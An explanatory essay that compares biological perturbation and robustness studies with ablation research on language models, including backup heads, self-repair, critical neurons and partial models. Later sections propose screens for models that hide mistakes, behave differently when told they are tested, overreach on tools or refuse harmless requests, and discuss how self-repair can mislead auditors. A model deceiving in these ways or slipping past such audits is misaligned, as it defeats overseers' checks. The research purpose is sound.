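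Whether two components interact can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose a model scores the correct answer 3 points higher than the wrong one, and two heads each contribute 2 points of this lead. Ablating one head reduces the lead to 1, and the model still answers correctly. Ablating both reduces it to −1, and the model answers incorrectly. The effects on the score add up, but the heads seem to interact strongly when measured by accuracy, because neither ablation alone changes the answer. Researchers should therefore look for interactions in scores or log-probabilities before drawing conclusions from accuracy.

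### Too many combinations

A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs of heads and about 166 million triples. If testing a combination takes one second, one machine needs about six days for all the pairs and more than five years for all the triples. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as the combinations get larger, and so is testing every pair of neurons in a large model.

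Yeast geneticists had this problem with triples of genes, of which there are about 36 billion, so Kuzmin and colleagues tested a sample. They crossed 182 double mutants with 1,182 single mutants. They chose most of the double mutants to cover a range of interaction strengths, numbers of interactions and degrees of similarity between the two genes. The single mutants covered about a fifth of the genome. They chose these by computer so that their known interaction profiles represented those of the rest of the genome with as little repetition as possible.

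Because two genes in a triple may already interact, the formula for a three-way interaction has to subtract the effects of the pairs:

$$\tau = f(abc) - f(a)f(b)f(c) - e_{ab}f(c) - e_{ac}f(b) - e_{bc}f(a)$$

Kuzmin and colleagues tested 195,666 yeast triple mutants and found 3,196 negative three-way interactions, or about 1.6%. These were generally weaker than two-way interactions and more often linked distant processes. About two-thirds of them made an existing interaction between two genes worse, and the rest connected genes that had shown no interaction in pairs. From this sample, the researchers estimated that yeast has about 100 times as many three-way interactions as two-way ones.

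That estimate is discouraging for anyone who hopes to understand a system by listing all its interactions. Prediction may be more feasible, because the three-way effects were mostly weaker than the pairwise ones and were more common among genes with related functions. A researcher studying a language model could similarly test a few hundred well-chosen pairs of heads against a representative set of other heads. But Kuzmin and colleagues could choose a representative set only because they already had a nearly complete map of pairwise interactions.

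### Ablation studies of language models

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes a search for counterparts in language models of aphasia, the loss of language that can follow a brain injury. The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They first set each attention head's output to zero, one head at a time. The models chose their words without randomness, so any change in an answer came from the ablation.

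| Model | Heads | Heads whose removal left the Cinderella answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 933 (91%) |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 1,600 | 1,305 (82%) |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 1,024 | 568 (55%) |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 569 (47%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 896 | 64 (7%) |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 9 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 336 | 1 (0.3%) |

(For GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B-chat and the Pythia models, the table counts heads whose removal left a classifier's score for the answer unchanged, so slightly fewer answers may have been identical.)

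These figures don't show that newer models such as Qwen3.5 have less redundancy than older ones. Pythia-1B, an old model, is about as sensitive as Qwen3.5-9B, and Qwen3.5 uses a different kind of attention in three-quarters of its layers. The figures also depend on the prompt. For Pythia-2.8B, the figure fell from 933 heads to 316 on the sandwich question. The exact wording of a long answer is also a very sensitive measurement. A slight change in probabilities can replace an early word, which then affects every later word, so the new answer may be different without being worse.

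The researchers then looked for sets of heads whose removal would produce a particular type of aphasia. In Broca's aphasia, people speak in short, effortful phrases with many small grammatical words missing. In Wernicke's aphasia, they speak fluently but say little that makes sense. The researchers trained a classifier largely on transcripts of people with and without aphasia, and used it to score each ablated model's answer. They removed heads in order of their individual scores until the classifier classified the answer as the target type, then put back any heads they could without losing the effect.

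This worked in 54 of 66 attempts. In one case, removing 101 heads from Llama-2-13B-chat reduced its Cinderella story to a few broken phrases, although the model still answered that it knew the story. The heads in each set depended heavily on one another. In the median set, restoring any one of 83% of the heads was enough to move the answer out of the target category. But only 13% of the resulting answers resembled healthy speech, and 80% were garbled in ways that human speech is not.

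On new prompts, models with Broca-like or Wernicke-like damage showed the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers, although most of the ablations did damage their language more generally. This result makes it hard to accept the researchers' conclusion that they isolated language functions to discrete circuits. Their search could try thousands of sets of heads against a single answer to a single prompt, so some sets may have satisfied the classifier by chance.

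Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, a November study, examined a much narrower behaviour. They wrote physics problems in four versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail. One problem asks for the torque on a system, which is 6.928 newton-metres, and mentions an unconnected wrench with a torque of 3.5, 6.9, 10 or 14. When the wrench's torque was 6.9, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's log-probability for the correct answer was about 10 lower than when it was 3.5. Mishra and colleagues took the largest such drop as the model's sensitivity $S$ to the detail, and measured the effect of an ablation by

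$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}$$

A recovery of 1 means the ablation removed the drop completely. On 20 problems where the drop was large, the researchers ablated four heads in layer 16 in every combination. Every combination that included head 11 had a recovery between 1.71 and 2.01, and no combination without it exceeded 0.24. Recovery was 1.85 for head 11 alone and 1.87 for all four together. None of the other three heads could replace head 11 or change its effect much, which the researchers could not have established by ablating only one head at a time.

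In the controls, random changes of the same size had a recovery of only 0.02, and the ablation did not reduce the model's accuracy on 40 other problems. But the ablation's recovery was well above 1, which means it reversed the effect instead of just removing it, so the model became more confident when the distracting number was present. The ablation also worked poorly on problems that restated a quantity in different units, and similar attempts in two other models had no reliable effect. The exhaustive test covered only four heads, so it cannot rule out interactions between head 11 and heads elsewhere in the model.

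### Shrinking a circuit until researchers can test it

Most circuits are too large to test every subset of their connections. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, which a computer can check quickly, but one with 400 connections has $2^{400}$. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) approaches this problem by changing the model. The method starts with all the connections in place, ranks them by their estimated importance for one behaviour, and cuts the weakest 30%. It then trains a small set of additional weights until the model's outputs through the remaining connections match those of the original model. If the model's accuracy or its general ability to predict text falls too far, the method undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

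Senthil Kumar applied this method to four simple behaviours in eight models with up to four billion parameters. The resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best standard method in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of eight on average. In 19 runs, the circuit was small enough to test every subset of its connections. Eleven of these circuits were minimal, meaning no smaller subset of their connections was enough to produce the behaviour. Most of the others had one to three unnecessary connections, though one had 12 connections where three would have been enough.

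He also ablated all pairs of connections in 48 runs, 169,476 pairs in total, and compared each joint effect with the sum of the two separate effects. Every circuit had at least one interacting pair, and a typical connection interacted with about seven others. Some of these interactions may come from measuring task performance on the accuracy scale. Ablating single connections was informative only in small circuits. In circuits with eight connections or fewer, typically every connection mattered on its own, but in the largest circuit for completing Python documentation, no single removal lowered accuracy by as much as five percentage points.

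These tests apply to the retrained model, which differs slightly from the original. The two gave the same answer on about 96.5% of test examples, and the retrained models were typically about 9% worse at predicting ordinary text by a standard measure. The method may also remove the redundancy that a screen is supposed to find. In the task of working out which of two people received something, it kept the three main heads that earlier researchers identified in GPT-2 Small but dropped three of the eight backup heads, which take over when the main ones fail. An overseer who wanted to disable a behaviour in the original model would need to know about those backups.

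### What replaces the missing part

Every ablation replaces a component's output with some other value, and the choice of value can change the result. Suppose a head writes 5.0 in some direction of the residual stream on half of all prompts and 5.2 on the other half. During training, later layers have adjusted to about 5.1. Zero ablation changes the value by about 5 and may do a lot of damage. Mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output, changes it by only 0.1. The damage from zeroing would show that later layers depend on a constant, not that the head supplies them with useful information. This can happen in GPT-2 XL and the Pythia models, where zeroing a head also removes a fixed term that the head adds at every position.

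Senthil Kumar objects to zero ablation because it can produce activations unlike any the model had in training. Researchers then cannot tell whether the component was important or the model was reacting to an unfamiliar input. Biologists have a similar problem when they cut a gene with CRISPR, because the cut can trigger the cell's response to damaged DNA, which changes the activity of other genes. Replogle and colleagues repressed genes instead of cutting them partly for this reason.

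Mean ablation can also create unfamiliar activations. If a head's output is always either +1 or −1, its average may be 0, a value that never occurs. Senthil Kumar instead copied the activation from a matched prompt with a different answer. Each copied value is realistic on its own, though the combination of values may not be. This method also tests only what differs between the two prompts. If both are in English, the test will not show that a head carries information about the language. An effect that appears under several kinds of ablation is therefore much more convincing than one that appears only when researchers set the output to zero.

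### Necessary parts and their functions

A component can be necessary for a behaviour without having the function that its removal suggests. Removing a car's battery stops the radio, but the battery does not receive broadcasts. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from its causal role, which takes a more specific prediction to establish. In their example, suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs circuits further along, so its immediate effect exaggerates what the region contributes. In neural networks, ablating a head can instead understate its contribution when later components compensate for the loss.

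A plausible description of a component does not show that the component matters. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, on data from Replogle's screen. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched known relationships between regulatory genes and their targets. Ablating the 50 highest-ranked heads did not significantly affect how well the model's internal patterns predicted the results of repressing a gene. Ablating 20 random heads significantly worsened these predictions, but only from 0.704 to 0.697, where 0.5 is chance.

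Kendiukhov also confirmed that the ablations had disturbed the model. Removing the high-ranked heads changed its outputs 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. Without this check, a failed ablation could have explained the lack of effect. Removing random heads was an equally important control, because it showed that the test could detect harm.

To establish what a component does, researchers can try to produce the behaviour as well as remove it. Mishra and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from Qwen's activations, on which problems the model would be sensitive to irrelevant details. They then added the direction that the classifier had learned to the activations on problems where the model had been stable. Even at twice the normal strength, this made the model sensitive on only 37% of those problems, so the direction captures only part of what causes the sensitivity.

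### What to measure

Neural networks are much easier to screen than cells. Kuzmin and colleagues estimated that their method missed about 40% of true interactions and that about 20% of the interactions it reported were false. In Replogle's screen, a typical guide reduced its target gene's activity by about 85%, and about 7.5% of guides also repressed a neighbouring gene. In a neural network, by contrast, a researcher can ablate exactly the intended part, restore it afterwards, and run the same experiment on any number of identical copies. Testing all 166 million triples of 1,000 heads would take about two days with 1,000 copies, instead of five years with one.

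Deciding what to record is harder. *mSphere of Influence*, a commentary on the yeast map, quotes a geneticists' adage, "You get what you screen for." Growth is a natural choice for yeast because it is much of what evolution selects for. The obvious equivalent for a language model is its average loss on ordinary text, but that average barely changes when an ablation affects only a rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs on one prompt in 10,000 and an ablation raises the loss on those prompts by 2, the average loss rises by only 0.0002. Accuracy can also miss changes. In another of Mishra and colleagues' problems, Qwen gave the right answer to all four versions, while its log-probability for that answer fell by about 1.

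Two components may also interact in one measurement but not in another. When biologists deleted pairs of signalling genes in yeast and measured the activity of other genes, the most common pattern was "mixed epistasis", in which different groups of genes responded differently to the same double deletion. A single number for the interaction between two attention heads could also be misleading if the heads compensate for each other's loss on one task but work independently on another.

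A screen for safety-relevant behaviour could use matched pairs of prompts. One prompt might give the model an opportunity to hide a mistake, while the other describes the same task without that opportunity. Another pair might differ only in whether the prompt mentions that the model is being tested. For each ablation, researchers would record how likely the model is to give an honest answer to each version, and how much the two differ. They could also record:

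- whether the model refuses harmful requests, and whether it refuses harmless ones;
- whether it tries to use files, tools or permissions that the task does not require;
- whether its written reasoning mentions the details that changed its answer;
- its loss on ordinary text and its accuracy on unrelated tasks;
- its activations in a late layer, which might reveal effects that nobody thought to list.

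Ablating each of 1,000 heads individually on 2,000 prompts takes two million runs. At one second per run, 100 copies of the model would finish in under six hours. Researchers should include random ablations of the same size and repeat any interesting result on prompts they did not use to find it.

The profiles would help separate specific effects from general damage. If ablating a head makes a model less likely to lie but also ruins its arithmetic, the head probably has no special connection to lying. A head that affects honesty only when the prompt mentions a test would deserve closer study. Even then, ablating it might make the model honest only because the model can no longer recognise the opportunity to deceive. Researchers could check this by asking the ablated model to describe the situation.

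If no single ablation changed the model's honesty, researchers would learn little about how the model produces deception, because several components might each be able to produce it. They would need to ablate pairs of heads, and could start with a sample. For example, testing 150 heads against 200 others takes 30,000 combinations, about 6% of all pairs. The sample should include heads with weak effects on their own, since two heads that can each compensate for the loss of the other may both look unimportant when ablated separately. Ablations cannot explain a behaviour that none of the prompts elicits, so for rare kinds of misconduct the choice of prompts may matter more than the choice of heads.

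## Robustness analysis: what stays the same when parts change

In robustness analysis, researchers disturb a system as they would in a perturbation screen, but they look for what stays the same instead of what changes. Calling a system "robust" tells readers little unless the claim names both the property that persists and the range of changes it persists under. For example, an airliner that loses one of its two engines can still fly but can't climb as fast, and how it performs on one engine doesn't show what would happen if it lost a wing.

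### How a bacterium adapts

*E. coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, interrupted by brief tumbles that leave it facing a random new direction. It is too small to compare the concentration of a nutrient at its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time and tumbles less often while they are rising. This works over five orders of magnitude of concentration. The textbook chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains that such a wide range is possible only because the cell adapts. When the concentration jumps, the tumbling rate drops at once, then returns to its earlier level over several minutes. Without adaptation, a cell in nutrient-rich surroundings would hardly tumble and could not steer.

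Receptors on the cell's surface switch between an active state, which promotes tumbling, and an inactive state, which nutrients make more likely. The cell compensates by attaching methyl groups, small chemical tags that make the active state more likely again. The enzyme CheR attaches the tags, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. To adapt exactly, the cell has to end up with the right number of tags at every nutrient concentration. Earlier models could do this only if their reaction rates had very precise values.

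Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed an arrangement that needs no such tuning. Receptors greatly outnumber CheR, so it always works at full speed and tags them at a constant rate $r$. CheB removes tags only from active receptors, and in the simplest version it does so at a rate proportional to their number, $A$. If only tagged receptors can be active, the number of tagged receptors, $M$, changes as

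$$\frac{dM}{dt} = r - bA$$

where $b$ is the rate of removal per active receptor. The number stops changing when $bA = r$, so the steady activity is

$$A = \frac{r}{b}$$

This result does not depend on the nutrient concentration. Suppose that CheR tags two receptors per second and that $b$ is 0.1 per second, so the steady activity is 20. The cell has 40 tagged receptors, half of them active. More nutrient then cuts the active share to a quarter, which leaves 10 active receptors. CheR still tags two receptors per second, but CheB now untags only one, so the number of tagged receptors grows until it reaches 80, when 20 are again active. Cruise control works on the same principle, adding throttle as long as the car is below its set speed.

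Barkai and Leibler's own formula also allows for a limit on how fast CheB can work:

$$A = K\,\frac{V_R}{V_B - V_R}$$

Here $V_R$ and $V_B$ are the two enzymes' maximum rates, and $K$ is the activity at which CheB reaches half its maximum. This formula doesn't contain the nutrient concentration either. When $V_R$ is much smaller than $V_B$, it reduces to a simple ratio.

The steady level is not robust. Halving $b$ raises it from 20 to 40 and doubles the time the cell takes to return to it after a jump in nutrient, but the cell still returns. Barkai and Leibler found the same pattern in a more detailed simulation. When they randomly raised or lowered every rate and protein concentration by a factor of two, more than 80% of the altered cells still came within 15% of perfect adaptation, although the time they took varied widely.

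### The test in living cells

Uri Alon and colleagues tested the prediction in 1999. They deleted the gene for CheR and put it back under the control of a chemical switch, so they could set the amount of protein. In the measurements that *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* reproduces, CheR ranges from 0.4 to nearly six times its normal level. As CheR increased over this range, the adaptation time fell from about 22 minutes to one, and the steady tumbling rate more than tripled. The precision of adaptation is the steady tumbling rate without the added nutrient divided by the steady rate with it, so a value of 1 is perfect. It stayed between 0.82 and 1.16. Adaptation also persisted when the researchers substituted a version of CheB that lacked a feedback loop many biologists had thought responsible for it.

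The large changes in adaptation time and tumbling make the result more convincing because they show that changing CheR affected the cells. However, cells with no CheR did not tumble, so precise adaptation is robust to changes in the amount of CheR but not to its absence. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* reports that altering any of the receptor sites where the tags attach also made adaptation less precise.

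Alon's group measured averages over many cells. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* reports measurements on single cells, in which the standard deviation of the precision was 40% of its mean. Differences in the ratio between two types of receptor could explain much of this variation. An average can therefore be stable while individual cells differ widely. Similarly, a language model's average score over many prompts may be stable while its scores on individual prompts vary widely.

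The wiring also affects which properties are robust. The bacterium *B. subtilis* has two feedback loops that *E. coli* lacks, and the model in *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* predicts that the steady signal level in *B. subtilis* barely depends on the amounts of CheR and CheB.

Barkai and Leibler hoped that robust properties would let biologists extract principles of cell function without knowing all the molecular details. Chemotaxis supports this, since biologists don't need exact reaction rates to predict that the cell will adapt. But they do need to know one detail of the mechanism, that CheB acts only on active receptors. If it also acted on inactive ones, the steady activity would depend on the nutrient concentration.

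### Different settings, the same rhythm

In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder built a computer model of a small circuit in the nervous system of crabs and lobsters. Three kinds of neuron in the circuit fire in turn, producing a rhythm that drives muscles in the animal's stomach. The researchers combined several versions of each neuron with many connection strengths, which gave more than 20 million model circuits. About 450,000 of these, or roughly 2%, produced a rhythm within the range seen in real animals. Some of them had almost indistinguishable rhythms despite very different neurons and connections.

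Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different arrangements produce the same behaviour. It differs from redundancy in engineering, where the spare part is a copy of the original. Suppose a system works whenever two quantities $x$ and $y$ multiply to 1. It works at $x = 0.1$ and $y = 10$, and also at $x = 10$ and $y = 0.1$. Averaging these two systems gives 5.05 for both quantities and a product of about 25.5, so a system built from the averages would not work. Marder and other colleagues had shown in 2002 that a model neuron built from average measurements may likewise fail to behave like the neurons the measurements came from.

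Degeneracy means there may be no single mechanism to find. A perfect description of one lobster's circuit could be wrong for another lobster's. Two language models trained from different random starting points could also perform a task in different ways, and one model could use different components for different prompts. A ranking of components averaged over many prompts might then not describe how the model handles any of them. In the example with $x$ and $y$, investigators would do better to look for the constraint that all working systems share, $xy = 1$. The separate values hardly matter, and partial models can take advantage of this.

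Arrangements of parts that behave alike in ordinary conditions may also fail in different ways. In later experiments, Marder's group warmed the crabs' circuits. The rhythm kept its pattern over a wide range of temperatures, but above that range it broke down differently in different animals. Two AI models with identical test scores could likewise behave differently in conditions the test didn't cover.

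### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The early studies of backup heads and self-repair in language models date from 2022 to 2024 and mostly used models that are now small or old. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this to keep the last group, the name movers, from attending to "John", so the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Researchers call this the indirect-object circuit because "Mary" is the indirect object.

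When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads compensated for much of the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. In the intact model, "Mary" scores 2.57 higher than "John". Ablating the three main name movers reduces this lead by only 0.28, so 89% remains. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

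In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter model and found that a later attention layer often compensated for part of the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that forces a network to cope with missing parts by switching off random parts during training, so the effect needs another explanation.

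In 2024, Vedang Lad and colleagues made even larger changes, deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. The first and last layers were much more sensitive than those in the middle.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in the same year that self-repair, in which other components compensate when one is ablated, occurs in several families of models. The compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting. Part of it came from the transformer rescaling the residual stream to a standard size before calculating its final scores. If ablating a head makes the stream 10% smaller, the rescaling multiplies everything else by about 1.11, so other components that favoured the same answer count for more. Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally counteract a head and do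 so less after it is ablated, and concluded that self-repair probably has no single cause.

### Whether anything is repaired

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the network mostly does not react to damage, although the term "self-repair" suggests that it does. In their account, some components, which they call counterweights, oppose others all the time, and ablating a component also removes the reason for the opposition.

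They asked four models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, whether simple statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just ablating the core, they varied its signal with a dial, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the core has its normal activation, at $\lambda = -1$ it has the activation from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between them. They then measured how much a later component $r$ contributes to the correct verdict, and found that a straight line fits the results:

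$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The first term is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core. A counterweight has a negative $\gamma_r$, so it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. The contribution of a spare part that switched on only after a failure should instead stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings of the dial predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

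This account could also explain why earlier researchers found self-repair erratic. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average corresponds to a different $\lambda$ for each prompt, so the counterweights respond by different amounts. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested one task with a one-word answer, and chose components whose outputs were related to words for truth and falsehood. When they applied the method to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights.

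Constant opposition is compatible with the fact that the backup heads Gong and colleagues study can look completely inactive in the intact model. Suppose that a head has $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$. With the core intact, the opposition exactly cancels the head's own contribution, leaving $1 - 1 = 0$, so ablating the head has no effect. With the core's signal removed, the head contributes 1.

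Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in an intact model cannot always distinguish a backup head from a useless one. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. On the indirect-object circuit, this method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, the figure was 40%, no better than chance. When they removed the name movers but held the heads they had found at their normal outputs, the lead for "Mary" fell sharply, which is good evidence that those heads compensate for the loss.

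Whole layers can also partly cancel each other's contributions. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. The typical cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The effect is absent early in training and develops later. When researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Deleting a layer should therefore do less damage than its output suggests, because the next layer would have cancelled part of that output anyway. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit.

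Researchers cannot find a backup for every circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for circuits that process whether a noun refers to something living. After removing each circuit, the researchers repeated the search on the rest of the network, and in four models they found almost nothing that could replace it. The search would have missed a backup spread thinly over a very large number of connections.

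### Robust yet fragile

Around 2000, Jean Carlson and John Doyle argued that systems shaped to withstand common disturbances often become very sensitive to rare ones. They called such systems "robust yet fragile", and one of their examples was a forest with firebreaks. In a simplified version, a strip of 100 trees has room for four firebreaks, and a fire burns every tree up to the nearest break on either side. Evenly spaced breaks limit every fire to 20 trees. But suppose that 95% of sparks come from a road beside the first 20 trees. Placing the breaks after trees 5, 10, 15 and 20 limits most fires to five trees, and lowers the average loss to

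$$0.95 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 80 = 8.75$$

If lightning later starts fires evenly along the strip, the average loss becomes $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 80 = 65$ trees, more than three times the loss with evenly spaced breaks. The forest became fragile because its owner used a limited number of breaks to protect against the fires that were common before.

Language models can also survive a great deal of damage and then collapse when they lose a few particular parts. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, added noise to a model's input to find the neurons whose activations changed most. They then set these to zero one after another until the model's perplexity on a short passage had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between. They tested 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Five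 neurons were enough in Llama-3-8B, where perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11 to 1.5 million. Three were enough in Gemma-7B, where it rose from 10 to more than $10^{21}$. (They count many more things as neurons than the MLP neurons discussed earlier, over a billion in their largest model.)

A model that gave equal probability to each of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged model's perplexity is higher, so the damage must be making it confidently predict the wrong tokens, not just removing what it had learned.

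The collapse can also be sudden. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 74% after they masked one critical neuron, 46% after two, and 0.0005% after three. They conclude that the neurons have to fail together, but masking neurons in a fixed order can't establish this. The third neuron might be enough on its own, and researchers would have to mask it separately to find out.

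As with attention heads, zeroing a neuron may cause damage only because later layers depend on a constant value from it. In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that setting a few extremely large activations to zero ruined a Llama 2 model, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference. Qin and colleagues say they ruled out unusual scale as the explanation for their critical neurons, but their masking also sets activations to zero. The collapse therefore does not prove that the neurons carry information about the text.

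It is also unclear whether Carlson and Doyle's explanation applies. In the forest, the fragility is a consequence of the protection, but nobody has shown that critical neurons protect a model against anything.

### What overseers can rely on

An overseer can rely on a robust property without understanding every part of the system. If a model refuses to reveal passwords however users word the request, and still refuses after engineers compress it or fine-tune it for a new job, the overseer has good reason to expect it to refuse after similar changes in future. Bad behaviour can also be robust, so evidence that a behaviour is stable is reassuring only if the behaviour is desirable.

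Self-repair makes some inspections misleading. An auditor who ablated GPT-2 Small's name movers and saw the lead for "Mary" fall by 11% might conclude these heads were unimportant, when they are the main heads that copy the name. Combined ablations can correct this mistake if the auditor finds the right combination.

Self-repair can also restore a behaviour that someone meant to remove. Deleting the three name movers to stop GPT-2 Small from completing these sentences would leave most of the ability in place. An engineer would need to keep finding and removing backups until the behaviour had gone, checking after each removal that other abilities had survived. Even then, further training may bring the behaviour back. In 2024 Michelle Lo and colleagues removed neurons that represented particular concepts and then retrained the models, which quickly relearned the concepts using other neurons.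 Relearning is a different process from self-repair, which needs no training, so each needs its own test.

In chemotaxis, adding nutrient suppresses tumbling for only a few minutes, because the cell adapts, whereas changing the amount of CheR changes the steady level of tumbling. Similarly, an engineer who understood what sets the level of a behaviour in a language model might be able to change that, instead of removing components one by one while others compensate. The comparison is limited because CheB responds to the activity it helps to control, while information in a transformer flows only forwards during the computation of a token. Compensation within that computation has to come from later components, so that is where to look for backups. Ahmad and colleagues found that the parameters alone gave a fair indication of which later components the core would affect most.

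### Stating and testing a claim

A useful claim of robustness specifies the property, the changes, the largest acceptable difference and the share of cases it covers. "The model's refusals are robust" specifies only the property. A more useful claim might be "On these 2,000 harmful requests, replacing any one attention head's output with its average lowers the refusal rate by at most one percentage point." In a model with 1,000 heads, researchers can check this claim completely by testing all 1,000 replacements.

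Researchers would probably test only a sample of the pairs of heads. If 300 randomly chosen pairs all pass, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of pairs would fail, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. But 1% of the 499,500 possible pairs is still about 5,000 pairs, and some of those failures could be disastrous.

Random tests are especially bad at finding rare combinations. Suppose a model collapses only when it loses three particular neurons together. A test that ablates a random 1% of its neurons has about a one in a million chance of ablating all three, so thousands of such tests would probably make the model look extremely robust. Researchers therefore also need to search deliberately for the most damaging changes, as Qin and colleagues did, and report the worst case as well as the average.

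They should also measure something they expect to change, as Alon's group did with adaptation time and Kendiukhov did with Geneformer's outputs, to check that the disturbance was strong enough. They can then increase the disturbance until the refusals fail, which shows how large the safety margin is.

Researchers can be confident that a property will stay stable outside the tested range only if they know why it is stable. Barkai and Leibler used their equation to predict which properties would stay the same, which would vary, and what would break the adaptation. If researchers know only that a model kept refusing in every test, they have no comparable way to tell which untested change would make it stop refusing.

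## Partial models and what they predict

Barkai and Leibler's equation is a partial model that leaves out almost everything in the cell, yet it correctly predicted what happened when Alon's group changed the amount of CheR. Such a model is useful only if its makers state its scope, it correctly predicts data they did not use to build it, and its users know where it fails. Barkai and Leibler's model, for example, fails if CheB acts on inactive receptors.

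A good fit to old data is weak evidence for a model, because a polynomial with 20 adjustable coefficients can pass through any 20 points. Modellers therefore hold back some data for testing. They should also compare the model's score with that of a simple guess, called a baseline. Several impressive models of cells have done badly in this comparison.

### Simulating a whole bacterium

*Mycoplasma genitalium* is a bacterium with only 525 genes. In *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012) simulated its life cycle from individual molecules upwards. They divided the cell's activity into 28 processes and modelled each with the mathematics that suited it. For example, they modelled metabolism by calculating the best use of the available reactions, and the breakdown of RNA as a series of random events. The submodels share 16 groups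 of variables, such as the numbers of each molecule and the cell's mass and shape. In every simulated second, each submodel reads the variables it needs, calculates its effect and updates them, much as the layers of a transformer read from and write to the residual stream.

This only works if the processes barely affect one another within a second. Karr and colleagues were in effect assuming that the cell is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, with one second as the "short period" over which its parts are independent.

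The resulting model is long, with more than 1,900 measured parameters from over 900 publications. According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, its code runs to nearly 3,000 pages. The model is still partial because genes with no known function do nothing in it.

Karr and colleagues deleted each gene in the simulation and checked whether the cell could still grow and divide. The results matched earlier experiments 79% of the time. This is modestly better than guessing that every gene was essential, which would have been right about 71% of the time, because those experiments had classified about 375 of the 525 genes as essential.

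The whole-cell model did worse at predicting growth rates. In *Accelerated discovery via a whole-cell model*, Sanghvi, Regot and colleagues measured all 86 deletion strains that survived and grew at a measurable rate. The simulated rate was statistically indistinguishable from the real one for 84% of them. But most of these strains grow normally, and the researchers acknowledge that assuming they all do would have been right 94% of the time.

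The model's mistakes were more useful than its score. In three of the strains it got wrong, a second enzyme could partly replace the missing one, much as backup heads do in GPT-2 Small. Nobody had measured how fast these backup enzymes work in *M. genitalium*, so the model used values from other species. Sanghvi and colleagues worked out which speeds would make the simulation match both the damaged and the normal strains, then purified the enzymes and measured their actual speeds. For one enzyme, the predicted speed was 0.46 reactions per second and the measured speed was 0.80. The three values taken from other species were wrong by factors of 10 to 10,000.

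Only three predictions succeeded, and one of them was just a minimum speed, which is easier to satisfy. But the model predicted quantities that nobody had measured in this species, which is better evidence than matching growth rates that are mostly normal. For the enzyme in the example, however, the simulation was more accurate with the predicted speed than with the measured one, so the prediction may have been compensating for an error elsewhere in the model.

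### A cell with 473 genes

Another approach is to simplify the system itself. In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues aimed to build a cell so simple that biologists could work out what every gene does. They started with a synthetic copy of a bacterium's 901-gene genome and tried to remove every gene the cell could do without.

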